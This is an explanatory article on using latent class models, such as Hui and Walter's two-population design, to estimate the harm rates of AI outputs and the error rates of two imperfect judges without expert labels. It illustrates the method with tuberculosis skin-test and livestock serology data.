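# Latent class models for estimating harm rates from two imperfect judges without a gold standard

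## Two judges, one set of outputs and no answer key

A latent class model is a statistical model for cases where nobody can observe the fact of interest directly and the only data are error-prone signs of it. Since about 1980, epidemiologists have used these models to estimate how common a disease is and how often its tests are wrong when no test is perfectly accurate. Walter and Irwig (1988) explain in *Estimation of Test Error Rates, Disease Prevalence and Relative Risk* that the name refers to each person's true status, diseased or healthy, which is hidden, although one can calculate its probability.

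The same difficulty arises with AI systems. A developer who wants to know how often a model writes something harmful may have thousands of outputs to check, and usually relies on other AI models, software classifiers or crowd workers, but these all make mistakes. If two such judges label the same outputs, a latent class model can, under certain conditions, estimate the share that is truly harmful and both judges' error rates without any expert labels.

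The harm rate, which epidemiologists call prevalence, is the share of outputs in a population that are harmful. A population is any group of outputs with its own harm rate, such as one model's answers to a set of prompts. A judge is anything that marks an output harmful or harmless. It can be an AI model, a person, the pooled verdict of a crowd or, in the medical cases, a test. A gold standard is a label we can treat as the truth, such as a careful expert verdict.

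Two numbers describe how good a judge is. Sensitivity is the share of harmful outputs that the judge flags, and the false-positive rate is the share of harmless outputs that it flags. Medical papers often report specificity instead, which is one minus the false-positive rate. A judge's gap, also known as the Youden index, is its sensitivity minus its false-positive rate. A judge with a gap of zero flags harmful and harmless outputs equally often, so its verdicts carry no information about which outputs are harmful.

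### Why the flag rate is not the harm rate

Instead of either of these numbers, most evaluations report the flag rate, the share of outputs that a judge marked harmful. Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, reviewed 76 papers on red teaming, the practice of deliberately provoking a model into harmful output, and found that 66 used a flag rate of this kind.

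They also ran eight automated judges from that literature on the same 1,040 responses, half from Llama-2 and half from Llama-3, two older Meta models. One of the researchers labelled every response by hand and found 4.2% of the Llama-2 responses and 5.0% of the Llama-3 responses harmful. The automated flag rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. The HarmBench classifier flagged 4.4% for Llama-2 and 1.9% for Llama-3, while OpenAI's moderation tool flagged 3.5% and 7.7%, so the two judges put the models in opposite order. Only the moderation tool's difference remained significant after a correction for multiple comparisons. The two orderings cannot both be right, and the hand labels are not a gold standard either because they come from a single annotator.

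The arithmetic behind such discrepancies is short. A judge's flags come partly from harmful outputs that it caught and partly from harmless ones that it flagged by mistake, which gives

flag rate = false-positive rate + gap × harm rate.

The examples throughout use the same invented figures. Judge 1 has a sensitivity of 0.80 and a false-positive rate of 0.05, and judge 2 has a sensitivity of 0.75 and a false-positive rate of 0.04. Model A has a harm rate of 2% and model B has a harm rate of 20%, and each has produced 1,000 outputs. Of model A's outputs, 20 are harmful and 980 are harmless, so judge 1 flags 16 harmful outputs and 49 harmless ones. Its flag rate is 6.5%, more than three times the harm rate, and about three-quarters of its flags are false.

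For model B, judge 1 flags 160 harmful and 40 harmless outputs, giving the correct rate of 20% only because the number of false flags happens to equal the number of misses. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* that an imperfect judge overstates low rates and understates high ones. The errors cancel when the true rate equals the false-positive rate divided by the sum of the false-positive rate and the miss rate. For judge 1, that is 0.05 / (0.05 + 0.20), or 20%. Judged by these flags, model B looks about three times as harmful as model A, but it is ten times as harmful.

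Harm rates as low as model A's are realistic. *Who Judges the Judges?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports unsafe-response rates between 0.93% and 3.35% for four large models given plainly worded risky questions in Chinese. At such rates, harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by about 30 to one or more, so even a judge with a low false-positive rate can flag more harmless outputs than harmful ones.

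### Correcting one judge

Solving the equation for the harm rate gives

harm rate = (flag rate − false-positive rate) / gap.

Epidemiologists call this the Rogan-Gladen correction, after Rogan and Gladen's *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (1978). For model A and judge 1 it gives (0.065 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 0.02, the correct rate. *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*, by Edwards, Zivich and colleagues, applies it to data from East Africa, where 12 of 225 pregnant participants (5.3%) tested positive on a rapid HIV test. Using a sensitivity of 0.941 and a specificity of 0.969 from an earlier validation study, the paper gets a corrected prevalence of 2.4%. The standard error is 3.7 percentage points, larger than the estimate, mainly because the validation study included only 32 people without HIV.

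The correction divides by the gap between a judge's sensitivity and its false-positive rate, so it is unstable when the judge is weak and undefined when the gap is zero. Fiedler (2026) stresses this instability for AI judges in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*. Wrong error rates can also produce impossible results. If judge 1 flagged only 3% of some model's outputs, the formula would return a harm rate of −2.7%. Usually, though, a wrong error rate produces a plausible wrong answer. If we took judge 1's false-positive rate to be 0.04 instead of 0.05, we would estimate model A's harm rate at 3.3%. Understating the sensitivity by ten points, at 0.70, would move the estimate only to 2.3%. Walter and Irwig describe the same pattern for medical tests, where false positives usually distort prevalence estimates more than misses do.

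The harm rate estimate therefore depends on knowing the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues estimate these from a human-labelled sample, as does *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026). But at a harm rate of 2%, a random sample of 200 outputs contains only about four harmful ones, which is very few for estimating sensitivity. Human labellers also make mistakes, and as *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out, a judge's measured error rates then describe its agreement with the labeller rather than with the truth.

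### Adding a second judge

Suppose, then, that no trustworthy labels exist and that both judges read all 2,000 outputs. Each output falls into one of four cells.

| Verdicts | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Both judges flag | 14 | 122 |
| Only judge 1 flags | 51 | 78 |
| Only judge 2 flags | 40 | 60 |
| Neither flags | 895 | 740 |

These are the counts that the error rates predict, rounded to whole outputs; real samples would scatter around them.

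The prediction assumes conditional independence, which means that the judges' errors are independent among outputs with the same true status. For example, judge 2 is as likely to miss a harmful output that judge 1 missed as one that judge 1 caught. The probability that both judges flag an output is then the product of their individual probabilities, which is 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60 for a harmful output and 0.05 × 0.04 = 0.002 for a harmless one. Model A's 20 harmful outputs should therefore produce 12 joint flags and its 980 harmless ones about 2, for the total of 14 in the table.

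A latent class model does this calculation in reverse. It assumes that outputs fall into two hidden classes, harmful and harmless, and that each judge has some probability of flagging an output in each class. It then finds the harm rate and error rates that best reproduce the observed counts. The model uses no expert verdicts, so "harmful" in the result means whatever distinction the two judges' verdicts both reflect. This is a limitation because, as Wan and colleagues found, some judges in common use count any response that is not a refusal as a success, while others count only output that could plausibly cause harm. With two judges of the first kind, the model would estimate the share of non-refusals.

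With model A alone, there is too little information to do the backwards calculation. The four cells must add up to 1,000, so only three of them are free, but there are five unknowns: the harm rate, two sensitivities and two false-positive rates. Walter and Irwig do this count for any number of observers. One observer gives one free number for three unknowns, two give three for five, and three give seven for seven, so a third independent judge would provide enough free numbers.

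Because of this shortage, more than one set of parameter values fits the same counts. Suppose model A's harm rate were 5%, the judges' sensitivities 0.54 and 0.47, and their false-positive rates 0.040 and 0.032. The 50 harmful outputs would yield 50 × 0.54 × 0.47 = 12.7 joint flags and the 950 harmless ones 950 × 0.040 × 0.032 = 1.2, again about 14 in total. The other cells match as well.

| Expected count, model A | Harm rate 2%, better judges | Harm rate 5%, worse judges |
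|---|---|---|
| Both judges flag | 13.96 | 13.91 |
| Only judge 1 flags | 51.04 | 51.09 |
| Only judge 2 flags | 40.24 | 39.99 |
| Neither flags | 894.76 | 895.01 |

If both judges do better than chance, any harm rate from about 1.2% to about 25% fits this table with suitable error rates. The rate is about 1.2% if neither judge ever misses a harmful output, and about 25% if neither ever flags a harmless one, in which case each catches only about a quarter of the harmful outputs.

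A quantity is identified if unlimited data would leave only one possible value for it. Model A's harm rate is not identified from these two judges, because even a million outputs in the same proportions would give the same range of possible values.

### Two tempting shortcuts

Treating one judge as correct is the easiest approach, but it can make the other judge look much worse than it is. If we take judge 1's labels as the truth for model A, judge 2 appears to catch 14 of 65 harmful outputs, a sensitivity of 22%, when its real sensitivity is 75%. This happens because 49 of judge 1's 65 flags are false, and each one that judge 2 correctly leaves unflagged counts as a miss. The same procedure gives judge 2 a sensitivity of 61% on model B, so it seems nearly three times as sensitive there as on model A, although the judge has not changed. Hui and Walter (1980) warned about this problem in *Estimating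 the Error Rates of Diagnostic Tests*, using the example of computer diagnosis, whose errors look worse than they are when researchers take a physician's diagnosis as correct.

Counting only the outputs that both judges flagged gives harm rates of 1.4% for model A and 12.2% for model B. Both rates are too low, because only 60% of harmful outputs are flagged by both judges. Counting every output that either judge flagged gives 10.5% and 26%, which are both too high. *Bayesian latent class analysis produced diagnostic accuracy estimates that were more interpretable*, a study of tests for tuberculosis outside the lungs, likewise concludes that fixed rules for combining imperfect tests give imperfect accuracy estimates. Agreement can still be a sensible way to sort cases. Yang and colleagues accepted the unanimous verdict of three AI judges as a provisional label, but had experts inspect a random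 20% of those unanimous cases, which gave them some chance of finding mistakes that all three judges shared.

Agreement statistics do not help much either. Cohen's kappa, which measures how far two judges agree beyond chance, is 0.19 on model A's table and 0.55 on model B's, though the judges are equally accurate on both. Walter and Irwig explain that kappa depends on how common the condition is and drops when it is very rare or very common.

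### What a second population requires

Hui and Walter solved this problem by applying both tests to a second population with a different disease rate. Model B's table adds three free numbers and only one unknown, its own harm rate, so there are now six numbers and six unknowns. We can also use it to test the rival explanation of model A, in which the judges' sensitivities are 0.54 and 0.47. With those sensitivities, model B would need a harm rate of about 48% to produce its 122 joint flags. Judge 1 would then flag about 279 of model B's outputs, but it flagged 200. The next section shows how to solve for all six unknowns, though the solution holds only under three assumptions.

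Conditional independence must hold in both populations. Hui and Walter thought it reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, such as an X-ray and a blood test. It is much harder to defend for two AI judges. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) lists what language models have in common, including training text, benchmarks, synthetic data and alignment methods. It drops the assumption and so produces a range of answers instead of a single one. Judges with the same blind spots agree more often than independent judges would, and the extra agreement looks like accuracy, so the estimated error rates come out too low. The estimated harm rate can also be far off. Lewis and Torgerson (2012), in *A tutorial in estimating the prevalence of disease in humans and animals*, analyse an example with 200 subjects and three tests in which the estimated prevalence is 18.3% if all errors are independent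 and 36.2% if two of the tests may have correlated errors on diseased subjects.

Each judge must also have the same sensitivity and false-positive rate in both populations, an assumption called constant accuracy. This assumption may also fail. Measured against the human labels of Wan and colleagues, the HarmBench classifier caught 17 of 22 harmful Llama-2 responses but only 10 of 26 from Llama-3, where most of its misses were answers to requests for misinformation. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) points out that when a judge evaluates agents, AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps, its error rates can depend on the record of steps it reads. Error rates measured on one agent therefore cannot, in general, be applied to another.

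Finally, the harm rates must differ. If model B also had a harm rate of 2%, its table would match model A's and would not help rule anything out. Lewis and Torgerson warn that the method can perform very poorly even when the rates are merely similar. A study should therefore ideally use populations with very different harm rates that are alike in everything that affects the judges. These aims can conflict, because prompts that draw out more harm may also draw out harm that is harder to recognise.

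## Two tuberculosis skin tests in two populations, 1980

Hui and Walter applied their method to the Mantoux and tine tests, two skin tests for tuberculosis. In a Mantoux test, a health worker injects a measured dose of tuberculin, an extract of the tuberculosis bacterium, into the skin of the arm. The tine test delivers tuberculin through several small punctures at once. A hardened swelling above a fixed size after 48 hours counts as a positive result.

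The Mantoux test was the standard in the 1960s, and the tine test was quicker. *Influence of the Prevalence of Infection on Tuberculin Skin Testing Programs* (Jekel, Greenberg and Drake, 1969) explains that researchers usually judged the tine test by its disagreements with the Mantoux test, as if the Mantoux test never erred. The tine test also had a poor reputation among people who tested schoolchildren. In Gaston County, North Carolina, 239 of 4,963 tine tests were positive, and only 55 of those 239 children reacted to a follow-up Mantoux test. Most of the positives were apparently false, but when only about 1% of children are infected, a false-positive rate of at most 3.7% is enough to produce this result.

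Hui and Walter used a study of 555 people in a school district in the southern United States as their low-prevalence population, and 1,322 people from a study at the Missouri State Sanatorium as their high-prevalence population. They reclassified the school readings with the sanatorium study's cut-offs so that "positive" meant the same thing in both places.

| Result | School district | Sanatorium study |
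|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 14 | 887 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 4 | 31 |
| Only tine positive | 9 | 37 |
| Neither positive | 528 | 367 |
| Total | 555 | 1,322 |

### The four cell probabilities

Let π be the prevalence in one of the populations, S1 and F1 the Mantoux test's sensitivity and false-positive rate, and S2 and F2 those of the tine test. If the two tests err independently, the model predicts these shares for the four cells:

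| Result | From infected people | From uninfected people |
|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | π × S1 × S2 | (1 − π) × F1 × F2 |
| Only Mantoux positive | π × S1 × (1 − S2) | (1 − π) × F1 × (1 − F2) |
| Only tine positive | π × (1 − S1) × S2 | (1 − π) × (1 − F1) × F2 |
| Neither positive | π × (1 − S1) × (1 − S2) | (1 − π) × (1 − F1) × (1 − F2) |

Each row's two entries add up to the share of the population in that cell. The school and the sanatorium have different values of π but the same four error rates, so there are six unknowns and six free numbers to estimate them from, as with models A and B.

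Hui and Walter estimate the unknowns by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed counts most probable. Because there are six unknowns and six free numbers, the best values are usually the ones whose predicted shares equal the observed shares exactly, and finding them means solving six equations. With more tests or populations, there would be more equations than unknowns, and a computer would have to search for the values that fit best.

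*Multiple populations*, a chapter of an online guide to these models, calls the two-population design "barely identifiable" because it has exactly as many free numbers as unknowns. Jones, Johnson and colleagues (2010) stress in *Identifiability of Models for Multiple Diagnostic Testing* that even an exact match does not guarantee a unique answer. The equations must also provide different information.

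### Solving for the six unknowns

The flag-rate equation for a single judge applies to each test. With G for the test's gap, it becomes

positive rate = F + G × π.

F and G are the same in both populations, so subtracting the school's positive rate from the sanatorium's removes F. What remains is

D = G × d,

where D is the difference between the two positive rates and d is the difference between the two prevalences. This gives D1 for the Mantoux test and D2 for the tine test. If we knew d, we could divide by it and have both gaps.

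To find d we need to know how often the tests agree. The covariance of the two tests within a population is

c = share positive on both − (Mantoux positive rate × tine positive rate).

It would be zero if the results were unrelated. In a mixed population it is positive even when the tests err independently, because infected people tend to be positive on both and uninfected people on neither. Since S = F + G, the model's share of people positive on both tests is

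F1F2 + π(F1G2 + F2G1 + G1G2),

and the product of the two positive rates is

F1F2 + π(F1G2 + F2G1) + π²G1G2.

Subtracting the second from the first leaves

c = π(1 − π) × G1 × G2.

Dividing c by D1 × D2, which equals d² × G1 × G2, removes the gaps as well:

r = c / (D1 × D2) = π(1 − π) / d².

There is one such ratio for each population, r1 for the school and r2 for the sanatorium, and the only unknowns in them are the two prevalences. Let s be the sum of the prevalences, so that the sanatorium's is (s + d)/2 and the school's is (s − d)/2. Substituting these into the two ratios gives

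r2 − r1 = (1 − s) / d

2(r1 + r2) = 1/d² − (r2 − r1)² − 1.

Rearranged, these are the formulas we need:

1/d² = 1 + 2(r1 + r2) + (r2 − r1)²

s = 1 − (r2 − r1) × d.

Everything on the right of the first formula comes from the two tables of counts.

| Quantity | School | Sanatorium | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mantoux positive rate | 18/555 = 0.0324 | 918/1,322 = 0.6944 | D1 = 0.6620 |
| Tine positive rate | 23/555 = 0.0414 | 924/1,322 = 0.6989 | D2 = 0.6575 |
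| Positive on both | 14/555 = 0.0252 | 887/1,322 = 0.6710 | |
| Covariance c | 0.0239 | 0.1856 | |
| Ratio r = c / (D1 × D2) | 0.0549 | 0.4264 | 0.3716 |

So 1/d² = 1 + 2(0.4813) + 0.3716² = 2.1007, and d = 0.6900. The prevalences sum to 1 − 0.3716 × 0.6900 = 0.7436, so they are 0.0268 in the school and 0.7168 in the sanatorium.

The gap is 0.6620 / 0.6900 = 0.9594 for the Mantoux test and 0.9530 for the tine test. Each test's false-positive rate is its positive rate at the school minus the product of its gap and the school's infection rate, which gives 0.0324 − 0.9594 × 0.0268 = 0.0067 for the Mantoux test and 0.0159 for the tine test. The false-negative rate, or miss rate, is 1 minus both the gap and the false-positive rate. All six results agree with Hui and Walter's published estimates.

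| Quantity | Estimate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence, school | 0.0268 | 0.0071 |
| Prevalence, sanatorium | 0.7168 | 0.0128 |
| False-positive rate, Mantoux | 0.0067 | 0.0038 |
| False-positive rate, tine | 0.0159 | 0.0056 |
| False-negative rate, Mantoux | 0.0339 | 0.0069 |
| False-negative rate, tine | 0.0312 | 0.0062 |

The standard errors for the prevalences are only slightly larger than an infallible test would give. If such a test had found 2.68% of 555 people infected, the standard error would be 0.0069, compared with 0.0071 for the latent class estimate. For the sanatorium, the two figures are 0.0124 and 0.0128. Not knowing the error rates therefore reduces precision very little in this example, because both tests are good and the prevalences are far apart. This is true only if the assumptions hold, since the standard errors measure only sampling noise.

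Hui and Walter also give the correlations between the estimates. The largest are −0.35, between the Mantoux test's false-negative rate and the tine test's false-positive rate, and −0.28, between the tine test's false-negative rate and the Mantoux test's false-positive rate. A person who reacts only to the tine test is either uninfected, with a false positive on the tine test, or infected, with a false negative on the Mantoux test. Attributing more of these cases to one error leaves fewer for the other, so the estimates of the two rates are negatively correlated.

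The estimates also divide each count into infected and uninfected people.

| Result | School: infected | School: uninfected | Sanatorium: infected | Sanatorium: uninfected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both tests positive | 13.9 | 0.1 | 887.0 | 0.0 |
| Only Mantoux positive | 0.4 | 3.6 | 28.5 | 2.5 |
| Only tine positive | 0.5 | 8.5 | 31.1 | 5.9 |
| Neither positive | 0.0 | 528.0 | 1.0 | 366.0 |

Someone who reacts only to the Mantoux test has about an 11% chance of being infected if they come from the school and a 92% chance if they come from the sanatorium. The expected counts add up to the observed ones exactly, but this is not evidence for the model, because six adjustable values can reproduce almost any six numbers. *On Model Expansion, Model Contraction, Identifiability and Prior Information* (Gustafson, 2005) makes the same point about conditional independence, which the data cannot test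 because estimating six values leaves no degrees of freedom in the tables.

The formulas also solve the invented example of models A and B. From the eight counts for the two judges, D1 is 0.135, D2 is 0.128, and the ratios are 0.607 and 4.954. This gives d = 0.180 and harm rates of 2.0% and 20.0%. The judges' estimated sensitivities are 0.80 and 0.75 and their estimated false-positive rates are 0.05 and 0.04, matching the values used to generate the counts.

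### A line through a curved surface

Geometry makes it easier to see why two populations are enough and one is not. The four cell shares of a population add up to 1, so we can draw them as a point inside a tetrahedron. Each of its four corners stands for a population in which everyone falls into the same cell. The school's point is close to the "neither positive" corner, and the sanatorium's is about two-thirds of the way from there to the "both positive" corner.

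Some points in the solid represent populations in which the two test results are unrelated. They form a curved sheet that Fienberg, Rinaldo and colleagues (2007), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation in Latent Class Models For Contingency Table Data*, call the surface of independence. On one side of the sheet the tests agree more often than they would by chance, and on the other side less often.

A population of only uninfected people would lie on this sheet, because the tests err independently among them. Its four shares would be about 0.0001, 0.0066, 0.0158 and 0.9776. A population of only infected people would also lie on the sheet, at 0.9360, 0.0301, 0.0328 and 0.0011. A real population is a mixture of these two, so its point lies on the straight line between them, and the prevalence is how far along the line it lies from the uninfected end. The school, with a prevalence of 2.68%, is 2.68%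 of the way along.

A single population gives us one point on the line but not the line's direction. Many lines pass through that point and meet the sheet on both sides of it, and each gives a different prevalence and different error rates. Fienberg and colleagues note that the lines joining pairs of points on the sheet fill the whole tetrahedron. A two-class model therefore fits any single table of two tests perfectly, so one table cannot show that the model is wrong.

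Two populations fix the line. If we start at the school's point and measure distance in units of the gap between the school and the sanatorium, the line meets the sheet where

t² − (1 + r2 − r1) × t − r1 = 0.

This quadratic equation has two solutions, t = −0.0389, slightly behind the school, and t = 1.4105, beyond the sanatorium. The line from the uninfected end to the infected end is therefore 1.4494 units long. The difference in prevalence is one unit as a share of that length, 1/1.4494, or 69%. The formula for 1/d² is the equation's discriminant, the part under the square root in the quadratic formula.

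The third possibility is that the whole line lies in the sheet, which happens if one of the tests is worthless. That test's results are then unrelated to the other's in every population, and adding more people would not help.

### Label switching

The line meets the sheet at two points, but the geometry does not determine which one represents infected people. The algebra has the same ambiguity, because d² has two square roots and d could be 0.6900 or −0.6900. The negative root gives a second solution that fits the counts equally well. In that solution, 97.3% of the school and 28.3% of the sanatorium are infected. The Mantoux test has a false-positive rate of 96.6% and misses 99.3% of infections, and the tine test's error rates are similarly high.

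Statisticians call this label switching, because the two hidden classes exchange names. Each prevalence becomes one minus its old value, each false-positive rate becomes one minus the old false-negative rate, and each false-negative rate becomes one minus the old false-positive rate. *A Dirichlet‐Multinomial Gibbs Algorithm for Assessing the Accuracy of Binary Tests* describes the choice as one between believing that the tests are generally good and that they are catastrophically poor. The mirror solution has harm rates of 98% for model A and 80% for model B.

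Hui and Walter remove the ambiguity by requiring the standard test to be better than chance, meaning that its false-positive and false-negative rates must add up to less than 1. This requirement has to come from prior knowledge, since the counts are the same under either labelling. Requiring it of one test is enough, because fixing the sign of the Mantoux test's gap fixes the sign of d, and the tine test's gap then follows from its own D. If D1 and D2 had opposite signs, one of the tests would be worse than chance under either labelling, which would be a good reason to check the data.

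Gustafson calls the restriction very mild in practice, and it is for most AI judges, since few people would use a judge that flagged harmless outputs at a higher rate than harmful ones. But whoever fits the model must impose the restriction explicitly, because a numerical search can otherwise return either solution. If a program averages over draws from both, every prevalence estimate will move towards 50%.

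### Equal prevalences and impossible answers

If the school and the sanatorium had the same prevalence, their points would coincide, and infinitely many lines would pass through that one point. D1, D2 and d would all be zero, so the formulas would divide zero by zero. There would still be six numbers for six unknowns, but three of the numbers would repeat the other three. Jones and colleagues warn about this kind of case.

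Hui and Walter suggest that the two populations could be subgroups of a larger one, such as males and females or different age groups. The split helps only if the subgroups differ in prevalence. Gustafson compares a split without this difference to sorting people by coin flip, which could not reveal the error rates of two tests. Splitting by age can also give the subgroups different error rates, which the method assumes are the same. Walter and Irwig mention that this may happen with mammography, because breast tissue changes with age.

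A small difference in prevalence between the two populations is nearly as bad as no difference. Gustafson calculated the typical error for 2,000 people in two equal groups, using tests with sensitivities of 0.80 and specificities of 0.75 and 0.90. With prevalences of 25% and 35%, the typical error in the estimated average prevalence is about 12 percentage points, large enough that the study might be futile. With prevalences of 20% and 40%, it is about half that.

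The same thing happens at low harm rates. Suppose we compared model A, whose harm rate is 2%, with a model C at 3%, using 1,000 outputs from each. On average, judge 1 would flag 6.5% of model A's outputs and 7.25% of model C's, a difference of 0.75 percentage points with a standard error of about 1.1 points. In roughly one study out of four, judge 1 would flag more of model A's outputs than model C's, and the calculation would start from a line pointing the wrong way.

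Gustafson also found that, in the cases he examined, a small difference in prevalence did more damage than a correlation of up to 0.5 between the tests' errors. This ranking applies to samples of 2,000. Larger samples reduce the noise from similar prevalences but not the bias from correlated errors, so for a developer with 100,000 outputs from each model, correlated errors matter more than Gustafson's figures suggest.

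Even when the prevalences differ widely, the formulas can give impossible answers. If the four people in the school who reacted only to the Mantoux test had reacted to neither, the Mantoux test's estimated false-positive rate would be about −0.001. Among 15 infected people, about 0.4 should react to the Mantoux test but not the tine test. If the count in that cell is zero, the equation balances only if the number of false positives is negative. The formulas also fail if the tests agree less often than chance in one population. The covariance there is negative, and the estimated prevalence is below 0 or above 1, or there is no real solution.

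Hui and Walter's remedy is to maximise the likelihood numerically while keeping all six values between 0 and 1. A common way to do this is the EM algorithm, which Walter and Irwig describe. It starts by guessing each person's probability of infection. It then calculates the prevalences and error rates from these probabilities, as if counting fractions of people, uses those rates to update the probabilities, and repeats both steps until the values settle. Because every estimate is a proportion of people, none can be negative.

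The remedy does not explain why the answer was impossible. Gustafson shows that sampling noise can produce an impossible answer even if the model is correct, and that strongly correlated errors can too. Noise is a reasonable explanation in a small study, but an impossible answer in a large study is better taken as a sign that an assumption is false.

### A simpler method for extreme prevalences

Greenberg and Jekel, who ran the school study, had already suggested an easier way to estimate the tine test's error rates. Their method treats the Mantoux test as correct, but uses the low-prevalence population only for the false-positive rate and the high-prevalence population only for the false-negative rate.

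Of the 537 people in the school who tested negative on the Mantoux test, 9 tested positive on the tine test, a false-positive rate of 0.0168. Of the 918 people in the sanatorium who tested positive on the Mantoux test, 31 tested negative on the tine test, a false-negative rate of 0.0338. The latent class estimates of these rates are 0.0159 and 0.0312. Both differences are well within one standard error, and Hui and Walter conclude that the simpler method, which treats the Mantoux result as correct, is adequate when the prevalences are this extreme.

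The tine test's false-positive rate can be estimated from the people in the school who were negative on the Mantoux test, because almost all of them are uninfected. Its false-negative rate can be estimated from the people in the sanatorium who were positive on the Mantoux test, because almost all of them are infected. Swapping the populations would be a serious mistake. In the school, the tine test was negative for 4 of the 18 people positive on the Mantoux test, an apparent false-negative rate of 22%. In the sanatorium, it was positive for 37 of the 404 people negative on the Mantoux test, an apparent false-positive rate of 9%.

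For AI outputs, the simpler method is likely to give a judge's false-positive rate but not its sensitivity. If we treat judge 1 as correct on model A, judge 2 flags 40 of the 935 outputs that judge 1 passed, a false-positive rate of 4.3% against a true rate of 4%. To estimate judge 2's sensitivity, we need a population in which nearly all of judge 1's flags are correct. Too few of model B's outputs are harmful for that, so the estimate there was 61% instead of the true 75%. Hui and Walter's method needs only that the two harm rates differ, preferably by a lot.

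### Two tests with the same ingredient

Hui and Walter checked their results against people whose true status was known. The sanatorium study had given both tests to 362 patients with pulmonary tuberculosis proven by culture, meaning that a laboratory grew the bacteria from a sample. If a culture is never falsely positive, these patients' results give false-negative rates of 0.0304 for the Mantoux test and 0.0331 for the tine test, with standard errors of about 0.009. The latent class estimates of 0.0339 and 0.0312 agree well with these.

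This is encouraging, but the check covers only the two false-negative rates, not the false-positive rates or the prevalences. It also comes from the same study as the sanatorium population, so some patients may be in both sets of figures. And patients with proven lung disease may react to tuberculin differently from schoolchildren who are infected but not ill.

The choice of tests is a bigger difficulty. Hui and Walter called independent errors reasonable for tests with unrelated bases, but the Mantoux and tine tests both put tuberculin into the skin and look for a reaction, so anything that disturbs the reaction can affect both. *Factors that May Affect the Skin Test Reaction*, a table of known causes of error, lists infection with other mycobacteria and vaccination with BCG, the tuberculosis vaccine, as causes of false positives. Its causes of false negatives include recent infection and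 overwhelming tuberculosis. None of these causes depends on whether a needle or several small points delivered the tuberculin.

The model assigns shared errors like these to the wrong class. Suppose that 20 of the 367 people in the sanatorium who were negative on both tests were infected but did not respond to tuberculin. The Mantoux test's actual false-negative rate there would be 5.4%, but the model would still estimate 3.4% because the counts would be the same. The culture check gives some protection here, because a rate of 5.4% would mean about 20 misses among the 362 culture-proven patients, while the study's rate corresponds to 11.

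The estimates have no similar protection against shared false positives. If 4 of the 14 people in the school who reacted to both tests had been exposed to some other mycobacterium, the school's true prevalence would be about 2.0%, not the estimated 2.7%. The Mantoux test's false-positive rate there would be about 1.4%, double the estimate. Shared false positives therefore raise the estimated prevalence, while shared misses lower it. This fits Vacek's result, reported by Walter and Irwig, that correlated errors can bias the prevalence estimate in either direction.

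Strictly speaking, then, the model's hidden class is "reacts to tuberculin" rather than "infected with tuberculosis". The two are close for most purposes. With AI judges, the gap between the hidden class and actual harm can be larger, for example when both judges count every response except a refusal as harmful.

The tests' accuracy may also differ between the two populations. The common cut-offs make the readings comparable, but schoolchildren may respond differently from sanatorium patients. The estimated sensitivities come almost entirely from the sanatorium, which has about 948 of the estimated 963 infected people. If each test independently caught only 80% of infected children, the 14 schoolchildren who tested positive on both would imply about 22 infected children, a prevalence of 3.9%.

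Hui and Walter's error rates fit the results of an earlier British study poorly. *Comparison of the tine and Mantoux tuberculin tests* (Lunn and Johnson, 1978) reports on 307 people who had the two tests on opposite arms. The Mantoux test was positive in 59% of them and the tine test in 3.9%, with another 15.5% doubtful. Under Hui and Walter's error rates, the tine test should have been positive in about 60%. Even if we count only Mantoux swellings of at least 10 millimetres, which 34.7% of the people had, the expected figure is about 35%. The difference could come from the reading criteria, the product or the people. Lunn and Johnson judged the tine test unsuitable for epidemiological work, although it caught 97% of infections in the 1980 analysis.

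## Animal disease tests whose accuracy differs between populations

The tine test may have done badly in Britain because it really was less accurate there, in which case no single sensitivity describes it. Veterinary researchers constantly face the possibility that a test's accuracy differs between populations. They rarely know which animals are infected, so they have often used Hui and Walter's design, with herds or districts as the populations. The design assumes that each test is equally accurate in all of them.

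### Rift Valley fever in thirteen districts

Rift Valley fever is a mosquito-borne virus that causes abortions in livestock and can kill people. *Comparison of Two Rift Valley Fever Serological Tests in Cameroonian Cattle Populations* (de Bronsvoort, Bagninbom and colleagues, 2019) compares two blood tests for antibodies to it. The usual reference test, PRNT80, mixes an animal's serum with live virus and measures whether the serum protects cells in a dish. It is slow and expensive and needs a high-security laboratory. The alternative is an ELISA, a commercial kit that detects antibodies through a colour change and needs only basic equipment.

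The team sampled 1,498 cattle in two regions of Cameroon in 2013, aiming for 15 animals from each herd, spread over three age groups. Both tests gave usable results for 1,473 of the samples. The team divided the cattle into 13 populations by administrative district. These give 39 degrees of freedom, while the basic model has only 17 unknowns: 13 prevalences and four error rates.

They fitted a Bayesian version of the model, which starts with a prior, a probability distribution describing what the researchers consider plausible before they see the data, and updates it with the observed counts. The prior for the ELISA's sensitivity centred on about 95%, following earlier studies, and the prior for PRNT80's sensitivity was vaguer. The prior for prevalence gave equal probability to every value between 0 and 100%. The results come with 95% credible intervals, which contain the true value with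 95% probability if the model and priors are right.

| Test | Sensitivity | 95% interval | False-positive rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELISA | 85.4% | 65.5–99.1% | 1.4% | 0.2–2.9% |
| PRNT80 | 84.4% | 66.0–97.3% | 1.9% | 0.4–3.5% |

The estimated share of cattle with antibodies was between 2% and 12% in most districts and close to 20% in Ngoketunjia, which has a large dam and swampy grazing land. The researchers concluded that the cheap kit was about as good as the reference test.

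The intervals for sensitivity are about ten times as wide as those for the false-positive rate because so few of the cattle had been infected. If the average prevalence was 7%, the sample contained about 100 infected animals and 1,370 uninfected ones. The imbalance was worse in an earlier study of brucellosis, a bacterial infection (Bronsvoort, Koterwas and colleagues, 2009, *Comparison of a Flow Assay for Brucellosis Antibodies*). That study tested 1,375 cattle from five districts with estimated prevalences of 0.5% to 2.1%. The new test's false-positive rate was between 2.3% and 3.8%, but its sensitivity could have been anywhere from 50% to nearly 100%.

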